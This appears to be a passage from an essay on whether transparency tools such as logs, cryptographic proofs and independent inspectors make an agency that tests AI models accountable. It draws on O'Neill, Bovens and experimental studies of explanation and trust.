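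O'Neill is sceptical that transparency builds trust. It can overwhelm readers with material they cannot assess, and officials who expect publication may write evasively. Transparency removes secrecy, but deception damages trust more and can survive in a published document. She prefers "intelligent accountability", in which independent people with enough time and experience examine the work and report in terms others can judge.

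O'Neill's argument favours inspectors over the bulk release of records, but the public still needs some transparency. Citizens cannot observe honesty directly, so they need evidence of it, and an inspector's assurance is weak evidence if nobody can check the inspector. O'Neill asks for evidence that people can assess. A short statement that the inspector redid 21 cases and found no error that changed a decision comes closer to this than a thousand pages of records or a promise. O'Neill has also suggested that institutions can show good faith by making themselves vulnerable, as a shop does by taking back unwanted goods. An agency takes a similar risk when it lets an outsider void its approvals.

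Experiments have found that openness has mixed effects on trust. René Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 students on an online course who graded each other's work. An algorithm then adjusted the grades to correct for bias. One group saw only the final grade, another also saw an explanation of the adjustment, and a third saw the grade, the explanation and the raw figures. Among students who got lower grades than they expected, the explanation raised trust, but adding the raw figures lowered it again. Students who got the grade they expected trusted the system about equally in all three groups.

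Other results also suggest that more openness does not reliably increase trust. In experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea, Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues (2013) varied how much participants learned about government decisions. The effects on trust were small and sometimes negative. In Swedish experiments, Jenny de Fine Licht and colleagues (2014) found that officials could make a decision seem more legitimate by explaining it carefully afterwards, even if they had made it behind closed doors. Careful explanations could therefore help an agency that must deliberate in secret, but they would help a dishonest agency just as much.

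Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) tested that danger more directly. They gave 30 people diet recommendations from a computer program with a real explanation, an empty one that conveyed no information, or no explanation. The empty explanation produced about as much trust as the real one. With roughly ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference, and a diet program is very different from a secret agency. Still, it shows why an agency should not treat a rise in public trust as proof that its checks work.

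A better experiment would show people reports from two invented agencies, one honest and one that had secretly changed a threshold. Researchers could then measure whether a log, a proof or an inspector's statement helped people identify the honest agency, and count a tool as a failure if it made them trust both agencies more.

### Rules nobody voted on

Some critics fear that, even if every proof is correct, an agency that announces a "mathematically verified" decision may persuade people to accept a rule that no legislature debated. People may also be less likely to ask who chose the threshold when the verification is more impressive.

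Without the proof, the agency would still apply the rule, and citizens would have less evidence about how officials used it. But proofs could also weaken the demand for debate about the rule. Agencies could reduce that risk by describing results narrowly. Readers are more likely to ask about the director if they are told "this model scored below a threshold that the director set in December" than if they are told only that the model is "verified safe".

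A stronger reply is to have the legislature vote on the arrangement. Mokrosinska's 2018 article argues that when a democracy passes a freedom-of-information law, it decides both what citizens may know and what the state may hide, so secrecy within those limits has the same democratic source as the right to information. Pozen similarly thinks voters can authorise a system of secrecy in advance if officials apply it faithfully and someone reviews it afterwards. But he denies that they can authorise deep secrets this way, because people cannot meaningfully consent to actions they have no means of discovering.

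The legislature could set the purpose of the AI tests, what kinds of facts an agency may hide, and who can make exceptions. The agency would then choose the questions and the threshold. A proof that officials followed the threshold would supplement the legislature's decision rather than replace it. Voters would still have only indirect influence, and legislators might approve a law they barely understood.

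### Explanation, questions and consequences

Just Security warns that campaigners often demand transparency when they need accountability, and that transparency is only one way to achieve it. Bovens defines accountability in terms of explanation, questioning and consequences, and the tools supply these three elements very unevenly.

Few of these tools explain why officials made a decision. A log shows when officials set a threshold, and a proof shows that they applied it, but neither gives the reasons for choosing 60 over 50, and nor do aggregate reports. The agency has to write its reasons down, and an inspector can then report whether they were sound. A cryptographic commitment to the written reasons stops officials from inventing better ones after something goes wrong.

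Effective questioning requires access. An inspector can call an official back when an answer makes no sense, and an auditor can demand the original evidence. Researchers can put new questions to the data but usually not to the officials. A citizen who notices a missing entry in the log can only write to the agency or find a journalist, legislator or judge willing to pursue it. But the log lets the citizen ask a specific question, such as "Why is case 17 still undecided after eight months?", which is harder to brush aside than a general complaint about secrecy.

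The technical tools can't impose consequences by themselves. Someone has to act on what they reveal, as browser makers did when they refused website certificates that weren't publicly logged. If an AI agency's proof failed, the approval would still stand unless a law made it invalid or gave someone the power to suspend it.

The public's own sanction is its vote, but voters choose a government for many reasons, and few will change sides over an AI agency's error rate. They have more influence if their representatives must act on the results of these checks. A legislature could require a public hearing within 30 days of any failed proof, overdue file or refusal to cooperate with the inspector. It could also make the agency's next budget depend on a recorded vote after the hearing. Citizens would then know which representatives had seen the warning and what each had done about it.
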